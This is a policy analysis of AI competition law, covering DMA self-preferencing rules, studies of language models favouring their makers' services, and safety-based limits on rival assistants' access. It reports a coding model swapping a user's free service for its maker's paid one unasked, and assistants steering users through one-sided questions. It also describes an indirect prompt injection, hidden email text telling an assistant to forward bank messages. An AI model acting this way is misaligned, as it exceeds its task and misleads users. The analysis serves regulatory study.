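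A shopping assistant can steer a user's choice through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which a favoured product excels. If the owner sells a laptop with a long battery life and a poor screen, the assistant might ask how long the user works away from a socket, but not whether they edit photos. A photographer who answers truthfully could end up with the wrong laptop, even though the recommendation follows from the answer. Someone who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong. The paper tests this in a simulation, so it isn't evidence that any company does it.

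### How much position matters on Google and Amazon

The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from ranked lists. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. The Commission found that Google showed its service at or near the top of its search results, while even the best-placed rival appeared on average on page four. The ten ordinary results on the first page got about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on the second page got about 1%. During the infringement, traffic to Google's service in the UK grew 45-fold, and some rivals there suddenly lost 85% of their traffic.

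Those figures measure harm to rivals, but users might still have preferred Google's service. Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a randomised experiment on local searches, such as those for restaurants. People were roughly 40% more likely to click on a box of results when it held content from across the web, selected by Google's ordinary ranking, than when it held only Google's content. Some of the researchers worked for Yelp, a review site that had long complained about Google, but the random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

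Amazon ranks its own brands alongside other sellers' products. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw, and reported in 2023 that Amazon's brands ranked above similar products. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products got. In 2024 Joel Waldfogel estimated the advantage at 24 positions on average, and found that it had shrunk from about 30 positions to 20 around the time the DMA began to apply to Amazon.

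These studies treat products as similar if they match on things researchers can see, such as price and ratings. Amazon may also know that its own batteries arrive faster or that fewer customers return them. The studies are therefore better evidence that Amazon's brands have an advantage than that shoppers are worse off because of it. The fall from 30 positions to 20 does suggest that Amazon could reduce the advantage when it had a reason to.

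### From Google Shopping to Article 6(5)

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the 2017 fine on 10 September 2024. Under the ruling, a dominant company that favours its own products breaks the law only if the conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. Davies points out that such conduct can be unlawful even when it improves the product.

Article 6(5) of the DMA requires much less proof. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The other €430 million of the €890 million total concerned Google's app store.

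PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* sets out the test in the full decision:

1. **Google offers a distinct service.** It does more than a search engine, and Google ranks it in the results, embeds it there or displays it alongside them.
2. **Other companies offer a similar service that Google also ranks.** The services must do similar tasks, but customers needn't regard them as substitutes.
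3. **Google treats its own service better.** Besides position, the Commission looks at how often a service appears, how much information and how many pictures it gets, and what users can do with it on the page.

Nine services met the test, including flights, hotels and a solitaire game that Google wrote. The Commission also objected to requiring rivals to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence, because that turns them into suppliers to Google's own service.

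The rule does not require proof of harm to competition or users. This makes it quicker to enforce than competition law, but it can also catch a preference that users like. Google may comply by giving rivals the same prominence or by removing its own product. If it removed its solitaire game, people who wanted a quick game would need an extra click, and competition would probably gain little.

The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company. Google had 60 days to comply, until around 21 September by PPC Land's count, and risks daily penalties if it doesn't. In July the Commission described Google's proposals for free shopping, hotel and flight results as substantial progress, and was still assessing Google's changes to shopping ads and sports. On the day of the decision, an industry coalition's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) called practical compliance the central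 unresolved issue.

### Whether an AI summary is a ranking

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its links) or AI Mode (its conversational search). Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission said in July that talks on those proposals would continue.

Davies argued in 2025 that an AI Overview isn't ranked, because it is a feature of the search engine and not a standalone product. On this view, tying is the better legal theory, since people who want Google's search get the summaries with it. They could avoid a summary by adding "-ai" to a query, but few would do so every time. Davies was writing about competition law, and the argument that Overviews aren't ranked carries less weight under the DMA, because the Commission's test also covers services that Google embeds in its results.

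The harder question is whether a summary is a distinct service. The Commission gives two ways to qualify. One is to let users do something beyond searching, such as comparing and filtering offers before a purchase. The other is to draw on a preselected pool of sources instead of, in principle, the whole web. Applied to AI summaries, the tests might work like this:

| Summary | Likely result |
|---|---|
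| Explains a news story using pages from across the web | Probably part of search |
| Compares hotel prices and lets the user choose dates | Distinct service |
| Gives football scores mainly from licensed data | Distinct service |

News publishers care most about the first kind, where their case is weakest. Google can point out that the DMA defines search results as information in any format. The Commission relied on that definition a week earlier, when it decided that chatbots with web search could receive Google's search data. It would be awkward to count a chatbot's answers as search when OpenAI wants data, but not count Google's own AI answers as search. The Commission could reply that only finding and ranking pages is search, and that writing a substitute for an article is a different task. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court interpreted the concept of a separate product narrowly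 in a case about an AI Overview, but the court acknowledged that the question was unresolved.

The Commission may not need to settle this to act against some summaries. Suppose a user asks how to get to Rome, and the summary shows Google Flights first, with prices, and rival sites only in a row of small links. Article 6(5) would probably apply, because Google Flights is already one of the nine services in the July decision and the summary is just a new place to display it.

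On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened a separate EU competition case into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers' AI advantages in data and infrastructure access*, the Commission is examining whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether its privileged access to their content puts rival model developers at a disadvantage. A ruling on payment for content wouldn't settle where Google may place a summary. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* quotes Ribera as saying that parts of the case "could have worked" under the DMA but that competition law was "much more effective".

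Davies suggests Google could switch off summaries for news searches, or rank Gemini's news summaries among the other results. Ranking them would make their position measurable again, though readers who want a quick answer might have to scroll for it. Neither change would bring back all the lost visits. Activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell by 25% after ChatGPT's launch, even though no search engine had placed ChatGPT above it.

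### Whether models choose their makers' services

Coding offers the clearest tests of bias in AI answers, because a program usually names the outside services it relies on. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, and analysed about 591,000 responses. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. The median was 0.80. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

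DeepSeek has no stake in Google, so that result looks like a bias toward what is common in training data. Gemini 1.5 Flash may instead be biased toward its owner, Google. It preferred Google in eight of 15 uses that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supported, while most of the other models tended to prefer Amazon. But Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, and Meta had no comparable reason to favour Google.

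Zhang and colleagues also gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of responses, the model replaced the service the code used with another provider's. In one case, Gemini was asked only to fix a bug but replaced a speech tool that was free to use with a paid Google service. In a small study with human participants, 87% couldn't directly notice such a replacement and accepted the code.

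Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, isolated the maker's influence better. They gave 20 programming scenarios to ten models from companies linked to a group of cloud or AI services (Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba) and to three models without such a link, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. For each scenario, several providers offered a comparable service. The measure is:

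bias = share of the model's choices that go to its maker's services − the same share for the unlinked models

If Gemini chose Google's services 55% of the time and the models not linked to Google chose them 40% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points. Six of the ten linked models showed a statistically significant bias of up to 18.8 points toward their makers' services when they wrote single pieces of code. When models worked as agents and built a ten-file project, the bias reached 39.2 points.

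Early choices also tended to carry over into later files. In the strongest case, after a model had chosen its maker's service for the first file, that maker's services made up 90.3% of the choices in later files that didn't technically depend on it. Some of this may be sensible, since a human programmer might also prefer one account and one bill. But the programmer might never have chosen that company in the first place, and switching ten files to another company's services later takes more work than switching one.

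### Training data, identity and intent

Subtracting the unlinked models' choices removes much of the effect of a service's general popularity, but it doesn't explain the remaining gap. Google may have trained Gemini on more of its own manuals and code because they were readily available or because it wanted Gemini to recommend Google Cloud, and Gemini would write the same programs in either case.

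Market share doesn't fully explain how often the models use each company's cloud services. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the models' cloud-hosting programs and Microsoft's in only 2%. Another possible reason for the gap is that Microsoft's customers publish less of their code.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed only the identity they gave a model, not its training. In 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries, they mostly asked models to match company or product names with good and bad words. With no stated identity, GPT-4o showed no significant preference between GPT and its rivals through the API. After the researchers added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, 98% of its answers favoured OpenAI over Google. When the line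 identified it as Gemini, only 10% did.

The effect was much smaller in realistic decisions. On a seven-point safety scale, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the scores were 4.57 and 5.12. Some of the bias therefore comes from the sentence in which the provider's standing instructions tell the assistant its name. This isn't evidence of intent, because a provider has an ordinary reason to include that sentence. Telling models to be neutral barely reduced the bias.

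Newer models may differ. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied the company named in the accompanying post. Naming OpenAI did not raise the estimates of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The models were making a forecast rather than choosing a product, so this is only a partial counterexample.

A regulator could need training records or internal messages to prove intent. A breach of the DMA doesn't require intent, but a fine requires at least negligence. A provider that had measured a 15-point bias toward its own services and left it in place would struggle to deny knowing about it.

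### How assistants choose products and apps

A marketplace can also influence a shopping agent that belongs to someone else. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time. They randomly changed positions, prices, ratings and labels in 500 trials for each of eight product types, and asked three models to buy one item.

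| Chance of choosing a product that starts at 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A marketplace that gave its own product the "Overall Pick" label could more than quadruple the chance that Gemini would buy that product, without changing the model. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product near the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner, and telling the models to ignore position barely reduced such effects. The agents saw only one page and couldn't open product details, so the effects in a real shop may be smaller.

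A model that recommends its owner's product may be favouring a well-known brand rather than its owner. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that three commercial models always recommended well-known brands when the products looked identical, but that this preference disappeared when there was any difference in quality. Testers who find that ChatGPT recommends Codex over an unknown tool should therefore check whether Claude and Gemini do the same.

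Owners' promises about selection leave them considerable room to favour their own products. As described earlier, OpenAI chooses which plugins ChatGPT promotes, and Anthropic ranks connectors by use. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee. OpenAI said that product results were unsponsored and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, having Instant Checkout was one of the factors in ranking them. If two shops sold the same kettle at the same price, the one that paid OpenAI a commission could come first because buying there took fewer steps. That ranking would be convenient for the user and profitable for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could tell how much each reason influenced it.

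### Neutral results, neutral procedures or disclosure

A duty of neutral results would limit how often an assistant recommends its owner's products. The limit would need a benchmark, and every candidate has problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest matching recommendations to market shares, but a new cloud company with 1% of the market would then get only 1% of the recommendations, even if its service were excellent. Matching the recommendations of models with no link to the products would copy those models' mistakes, such as DeepSeek's heavy use of Google for speech. If Google's service is the best one for a task, a quota would make Gemini give worse advice.

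A duty of neutral procedure would instead require the provider to judge its own products by the same criteria and information as everyone else's. It could forbid instructions to favour the provider's products, hidden bonuses in ranking and one-sided questions. It might also require the assistant to compare products without a line identifying the assistant's maker. This duty fits Article 6(5) well and still allows the provider's product to come first if it is better. However, a model can learn a bias in training and apply it even under a neutral procedure, so the provider would also have to test the results.

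Disclosure is the least intrusive remedy. An assistant could tell users when its owner makes the product it recommends, or when it has replaced a service in their code. The second notice would help users catch the kind of replacement that most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study missed. It would help less if a user lets an agent write ten files and never reads them.

Showing users the alternatives may work better than a label. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve models and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, though it didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. An assistant could offer this kind of table by default whenever its owner's product is a candidate. The owner might still choose which rivals and features to include, so the procedural duty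 would have to cover that choice.

Neutral procedure is the most defensible of the three legal duties, and measured results should be treated as a reason to investigate. If a provider's coding agent chose the provider's own cloud 39 percentage points more often than unlinked models did, the provider would have to explain the gap. It could defend itself by showing that its service was cheaper or faster for those tasks, but not by saying that nobody had told the model to prefer it.

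## Safety and quality standards as reasons to refuse or limit access

A provider that favours its own product will often give quality or safety as the reason, and the reason may be true. A carelessly built assistant that can operate a banking app could empty the user's account, so Google needs a way to keep such assistants off Android phones. But Google could use the same power to block a well-built assistant that competes with Gemini. An access rule has to let Google exclude careless developers without letting it exclude OpenAI for being a rival.

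### Standards set by regulators

In a 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek proposed that regulators, instead of providers, choose the standards. Alongside competition rules, regulators would require the most capable models to meet standards for safety, privacy, reliability and interoperability. In a market with many sellers, customers can switch away from an unreliable model, which pressures sellers to maintain quality. They expected only a few sellers of foundation models, which would weaken that pressure, so they wanted regulators to check quality too.

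These standards would apply to the model's maker, not to its customers, but they would also help with disputes over access. If a public standard specified how well an assistant must resist attacks, Google could ask rivals to meet it and would find it hard to justify asking for more. Because the list includes interoperability as well as safety, a provider couldn't satisfy the regulator with a safe model that nothing else could connect to.

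Useful standards for AI agents barely exist yet. Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) point out in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that Europe's telecoms standards body published its first baseline security standard for AI models only in December 2025, and that the standard doesn't address the risks specific to agents. Until regulators have better standards, platforms will write many of the tests themselves.

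### What the integrity defence allows

Article 6(7) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires a gatekeeper to open phone functions, but lets it take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The gatekeeper must justify those measures.

Integrity is narrower than security or privacy. An app that overwrites part of Android damages its integrity. If an app reads a user's messages with permission and then sells them, it harms the user's privacy, but Android keeps working normally.

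The Commission relied on this distinction in March 2025, when it told Apple to open iPhones to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. As Alba Ribera Martínez explains for Wolters Kluwer, the Commission found that EU lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as possible justifications but had accepted only integrity. A headphone maker still had to obey EU privacy and security law, but Apple could not take on the role of enforcing it.

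The Commission also refused to let Apple decide which developers deserved access. It called trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", so Apple couldn't reject a company just for being an outsider. Apple could use only measures that others could verify. For example, it might require encryption that its own headphones also use, and an engineer could check whether a rival's headphones had it.

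### How Google may certify rival assistants

The July 2026 decision on Android gives Google more control than Apple got. For five of the 11 features, Google may require outside developers to meet eligibility conditions before getting access. These five let an assistant operate other apps on screen, call the actions that apps offer, change system settings, search the data that apps store on the phone, and make suggestions based on what the user is doing. Ribera Martínez observes that these are almost exactly the features that matter most to a competing assistant. Developers need no certification for the other six, which include wake words and live microphone access.

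According to the European Commission, the conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must concern privacy, security or integrity. Google may not add commercial requirements, so it couldn't demand a share of an assistant's revenue. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, consult developers and the Commission, and publish the final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Independent certifiers as well as Google will assess assistants, and each application must get a decision within four weeks.

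A developer that applied on the first day would have an answer by 29 May, two months before the deadline for opening the features. If it failed, spent two months fixing the problem and applied again, it might not get a second answer until late August, after the features had opened to others.

Some conditions concern the assistant's security, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Others concern the developer, which must keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities and have a process for testing the assistant's resilience. An assistant may also need "advanced reasoning capabilities" to interpret what a user wants and act on it. This last condition is odd as a safety measure, because a simple assistant that only reorders groceries may be safer than one that can plan a holiday, but would have more trouble qualifying.

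Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Ribera Martínez compares this to Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, which has wrongly flagged harmless apps. She objects that the decision leaves Google to judge what counts as consistent evidence. Google also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certification and chooses the body that hears appeals. A developer that wins its appeal after three weeks may still have lost many users to Gemini.

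### Whether agents justify the difference

Ribera Martínez calls the scheme a "blatant contradiction" of the Apple decision because several of the conditions ultimately depend on whether Google trusts the developer. She thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than headphones.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest message from the bank to the sender's address and then delete the email. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the sender's instruction. If it does, an assistant that can only write summaries will produce a strange summary, while one that can operate the mail app will send the bank's message to the sender.

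Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) notes that the security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top vulnerability of language models in 2025. Headphones cannot be tricked into forwarding email, so the Commission has grounds for treating them differently from AI assistants. The danger grows with what an assistant can do, which supports restricting the features that let it act in other apps.

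Hidden instructions could also hijack Gemini. Colville (2026) notes in *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* that people have found vulnerabilities in Gemini several times. This is a reason to test every assistant, including Google's, but the Commission describes certification only for outside products.

Google thinks the scheme gives it too little control. On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argued that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access, and that the ruling removes this safeguard. Kleidermacher and Liderman object that an independent certifier could approve an assistant without Google's oversight. They want Google and phone makers to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation.

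That complaint is hard to reconcile with Ribera Martínez's account, in which Google already approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. Both could be partly right if Google chooses the testing laboratories but can't review each assistant they pass. That division of work would be sensible as long as Google couldn't drop a laboratory for passing too many rivals. Twelve security specialists support Google's position. They know the subject, but several work for companies that test or certify products and might earn fees from a larger scheme.

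Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that Google must let users bypass certification and give any app the power to operate other apps. The Commission's summary doesn't mention a bypass. If there is one, it would help a developer whom Google had wrongly rejected, because users could still choose its assistant. It would also help scammers who phone people and talk them through the settings. A one-day wait before the change takes effect would defeat many such calls, because scammers usually rely on urgency.

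They are also alarmed that any app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. The Commission says this access is subject to the same user consent and awareness requirements as Google's own, so it shouldn't be hidden. But users do agree to things they haven't read. Apple raised a related concern about the April draft, that voice-activated assistants might record people by accident. If each assistant mistakes background speech for its wake word once a week, a phone with four of them makes four accidental recordings a week. Certifying each assistant separately wouldn't stop these errors from adding up.

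Colville, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, accepts that openness gives attackers more opportunities. But he points out that desktop systems have let outsiders extend them for decades without a general collapse in security. He also asks why Apple allows other companies' AI systems on Macs if they are so dangerous. Năsulea and Năsulea counter with the example of CrowdStrike, a security company with deep access to Windows, whose faulty update in 2024 crashed computers around the world. The crash shows the danger of deep access, but a certifier would probably have approved CrowdStrike, which was a respected company.

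EU competition commissioner Ribera told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). No certification scheme could justify that much confidence. When the EU's General Court rules on Google's appeal, it may have to decide how much risk the integrity defence covers.

### Tiered access

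In April 2026, before the Commission published its draft, Năsulea and Năsulea proposed a different arrangement that divides access into three tiers. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, published their paper.

| Tier | What the developer could use | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary app functions | Registration |
| 2 | Microphone, screen reading, sensors, wake words and AI chips | An independent audit under the Cyber Resilience Act |
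| 3 | Search and usage data | A data protection assessment, plus limits on using and keeping the data |

The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products. Năsulea and Năsulea argue that it conflicts with the DMA because it requires products to limit outsiders to the minimum access they need, while the DMA requires access equal to Gemini's. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest. If ordering a meal requires reading the screen, a rival's assistant needs to read it just as much as Gemini does. If it doesn't, Google could remove that access from both.

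Their second tier mostly covers what an assistant can hear and see, while the Commission's restricted list mostly covers what it can do. The Commission's list better addresses the danger of hidden instructions, because an assistant that hears a conversation can't transfer money unless it can also operate an app. The tiers would protect people better from apps built to spy on them, but would make the developer of a harmless voice-controlled timer pay for an audit if it wanted its own wake word.

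The advantage of the tiers is that the law, not Google, sets the test. Năsulea and Năsulea cite EU payment rules, which tie access to sensitive financial data to stronger security. Under those rules, public authorities license the firms that want access to bank accounts, so a bank can't keep out a competitor by judging it untrustworthy. Năsulea and Năsulea also want an automatic review when AI capabilities change significantly, which would be useful for a decision that has to cover both today's assistants and whatever Google and its rivals release in 2028.

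### What the neutrality bill exempts

The model neutrality bill that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted has three safety exceptions, one of which doesn't work. Each begins by saying that nothing in the law "shall be construed to require" a provider to do certain things. Under (d)(1), a provider doesn't have to give access to companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain federal lists, such as sanctions lists. Under (d)(2), it doesn't have to obstruct compliance with a law or court order.

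Clause (d)(3) continues the same sentence with "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" and with preventing or responding to security incidents. Read literally, the clause means a provider doesn't have to protect against fraud. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant that a provider may do so, since in the body of their paper they call it legitimate to refuse terrorists and criminal groups and to slow down spammers.

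The mistake wouldn't matter much under the bill's general rule, which forbids only unreasonable discrimination, because a court would hardly find it unreasonable to close a fraudster's account. But the bill's outright bans have no such qualification. Suppose an attack disables half of Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic restores Amazon's service first because thousands of companies reach Claude through Amazon. Amazon is an investor, so this could break the ban on favouring affiliates when computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic would need to rely on (d)(3), which as written wouldn't protect it.

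Changing "require" to "prevent" in (d)(3) would fix the grammar but let a provider describe almost any cutoff as protection against deception. A better clause could follow the DMA's wording, so that nothing in the law prevents necessary and proportionate measures against these dangers, provided the company justifies them. The bill's transparency rules also don't entitle a customer to notice, reasons or an appeal.

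### A test of good faith

A regulator can rarely prove why a company refused a customer, but it can check how the company went about it. The Android scheme, the Apple decision and the gaps in the bill suggest five conditions for accepting a safety or quality reason:

1. The provider published its criteria before it refused anyone.
2. Its own products have to meet the same criteria.
3. The measure is no stricter than the danger requires.
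4. Someone independent assesses whether the customer meets the criteria.
5. The customer can appeal to a body that the provider doesn't control.

Google's scheme meets the first condition. It meets the second only if Gemini has to pass the same tests, and the requirement for advanced reasoning is hard to defend under the third. The scheme partly meets the fourth condition, but it falls short of the fifth because Google picks the appeal body.

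A provider could satisfy all five and still exclude small rivals. Suppose an independent security test costs €200,000 for each new version of an assistant. That is two cents per user for a company with 10 million users, and €20 per user for one with 10,000. Even if the test is justified, the larger company might welcome it because it burdens smaller rivals more. Public funding for small applicants, or cheaper tests for assistants that do less, would reduce this effect without lowering the standard.

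### A customer suspected of misuse

Suppose a model provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 use its model for fraud. Its detection software flags 90 of them, but it also flags 1% of the honest customers, which is 999 companies. Only about one in 12 flagged accounts belongs to a fraudster, so permanently closing them all would mostly punish honest customers. Anthropic ran into this problem on a smaller scale in January 2026, when its filters wrongly banned some subscribers who had used outside tools.

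A short suspension followed by a human review would satisfy the third condition much better. When the customer is itself a platform, the provider could also act against the individual user. If one programmer among a coding tool's 50,000 users is writing malware, the provider can ask the tool's developer to block that person. Closing the whole account would make sense only if the developer refused or couldn't identify the user.

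The provider can't follow the first condition completely, because publishing its detection methods would help fraudsters evade them. It could publish what it forbids and show the methods to an independent assessor in confidence. For the most serious dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, it would also have to suspend access before hearing an appeal.

### A rival suspected of copying the model

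Copying by distillation leaves traces in a customer's traffic. If a competitor sends five million questions in a week, on subjects from tax law to organic chemistry, it may be collecting training data, or it may be comparing models before choosing one, although that would normally take far fewer. A cap on volume would let a real comparison continue while making copying much slower.

A provider shouldn't automatically be allowed to call a restriction on copying its model a safety measure. Copying doesn't affect the provider's servers, so it wouldn't threaten integrity as the Apple decision uses the term, and the main loss is commercial. Copying becomes a safety problem when the copy gains a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards, for example when it learns to find security flaws but not to refuse criminals. The provider should have to say which of these harms it is trying to prevent,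 because a restriction on cybersecurity answers would address the danger without affecting a rival's legal or accounting product.

The second condition does not work here. A company is entitled to train new models on its own model's answers, so applying the ban to itself would make no sense. It is more useful to compare how the provider treats different customers. If it lets a startup it has invested in train on its answers but cuts off an independent competitor for doing the same, copying is probably not the real reason for the refusal.

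### A model for chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos, only to partners it had chosen, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which have invested in Anthropic.

The safety argument for a limited release is strong. If everyone got the model on the same day, criminals could use it to look for flaws at the same time as the companies trying to fix them. Giving those companies the model a few months early lets them fix the worst flaws first. A rule that every customer must get a model on the same day would remove that protection.

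The choice of partners is more open to question. Those four companies run software that a large part of the world depends on, so a neutral criterion would probably have selected them too. But if two security companies compete for the same customers and only one gets the model, that company will find more flaws and win more business, even if the other would have handled the model just as carefully.

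Anthropic could meet most of the five conditions by publishing how it selects partners, accepting applications and letting an outside body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, review its refusals. It could also limit how partners use the model. If they may use it only to repair existing software, not to build products for sale, a competitor without access is at much less of a disadvantage.

### Limits that come from the government

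Sometimes the government decides to limit access, rather than the provider. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

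The neutrality bill would treat an order differently from a request. Clause (d)(2) protects a provider that obeys the law, which would cover Anthropic's withdrawal. A request isn't law, so OpenAI would have to show that limiting access to GPT-5.6 was reasonable. That should be easy if officials chose who could use the model, and harder if OpenAI chose the users itself and left out its competitors.

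The test of good faith works badly for such decisions, because officials may keep their criteria secret for reasons of national security and a developer can't appeal against a request made to the provider. A narrower safeguard would be to give outside developers the technical documentation when the government starts examining a model. If the examination takes 30 days, the provider could use that time to adapt its own coding tool to the model. The documentation would let outside developers prepare too, without giving them the model.

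### A model that only its maker uses

A provider may also withhold a model from all its customers while using it internally. This could count as discrimination only under a rule that also covers the provider's own products.

Suppose the unreleased model helps the provider's engineers finish each new feature for its coding tool in six weeks instead of ten. In six months they complete four features, while an equally good team at an independent company completes two. The independent company has fallen behind because it couldn't buy access to the model.

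A provider can have a good safety reason to give its own employees access to a model that it withholds from customers. It can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and it can remove their access in minutes. This reason is strong when employees use the model for research and testing. It is less convincing when they use it to work on products that compete with customers' products, and it fails if the provider puts the model into its own application for the public to use. A fair rule would require the same safeguards for a request for help with a security flaw whether it came through Anthropic's Claude Code or a customer's product such as Cursor.

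The five conditions give little help when a provider uses an unreleased model internally, because nobody has applied for access and so there is no refusal to appeal. Forcing the provider to release the model could protect competition between coding tools, but it could also put a dangerous model on the market. A regulator could instead require the provider to report when its product teams start using an unreleased model. After a set period, such as six months, the provider would have to offer the model to outside developers under equivalent safeguards or explain why those developers couldn't use it safely. The regulator would need the expertise to judge that explanation and the freedom to accept it.

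## Which companies the rules should bind

A duty to serve rivals or to treat them equally could bind a handful of companies or everyone who sells an AI model. Competition law binds companies one case at a time, after an authority or court finds them dominant. The DMA binds companies designated in advance, mostly by size. The neutrality bill that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted at Vanderbilt would cover every provider of a foundation model.

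| Company | Competition law | DMA in December 2026 | Neutrality bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, if an authority finds it dominant among assistants | Nothing, though ChatGPT is a candidate | GPT models |
| Anthropic | Claude's API, if its lead in American spending holds in the relevant market | Nothing | Claude models |
| Google | Search and Android | Search, Android and six other services, including AI features built into them | Gemini models |
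| Meta | WhatsApp, on the Commission's provisional view | WhatsApp, Messenger, Facebook, Instagram and advertising | Muse Spark |
| Small provider of open-weight models | Nothing | Nothing | Its models |

The bill could fill a gap in the DMA but couldn't replace it, because the bill covers every company in the table, though not every service. Poke's maker wanted to reach people on WhatsApp, not buy a model from Meta, so a rule protecting Meta's model customers wouldn't have helped it. The bill also wouldn't open Android's wake-word chip to a rival assistant.

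Competition law can reach any service, including a model API, but a finding of dominance can go out of date. In Menlo's figures, OpenAI led in business use at the end of 2023 but not by mid-2025. An authority that opened a case in 2023 could still have punished OpenAI for its conduct that year, but an order about future conduct would have bound a company that no longer led the market.

The methods differ most in how they treat small providers. The bill has no minimum size, so a company of 20 people that publishes an open-weight model and sells access to a hosted copy would owe the same duties as Anthropic. Yet its customers can download the model or, if the licence allows, rent it from another host, so it has less power over its customers than any other company in the table.

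### The gap in the DMA

The DMA applies to ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging, cloud computing and virtual assistants. Foundation models aren't on the list. A company becomes a gatekeeper for a particular service, and the Commission presumes that it qualifies if it passes three tests:

1. Its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one.
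2. The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
3. The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

If a service falls below these thresholds, the European Commission can still designate it after a market investigation. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed seven gatekeepers in April: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. None of their 23 designated services was an assistant or a cloud service.

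The European Commission's *DMA Review* explains that AI can come under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in two ways. It can be part of a service the Commission has already designated, as AI Overviews are part of Google Search, or it can fit one of the law's listed categories itself. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank generally sceptical of platform regulation, points out in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* that the Commission is also limited to the listed categories when it designates companies it expects to become entrenched soon. The Commission therefore can't designate a model's maker for a service that isn't on the list, however important the model becomes.

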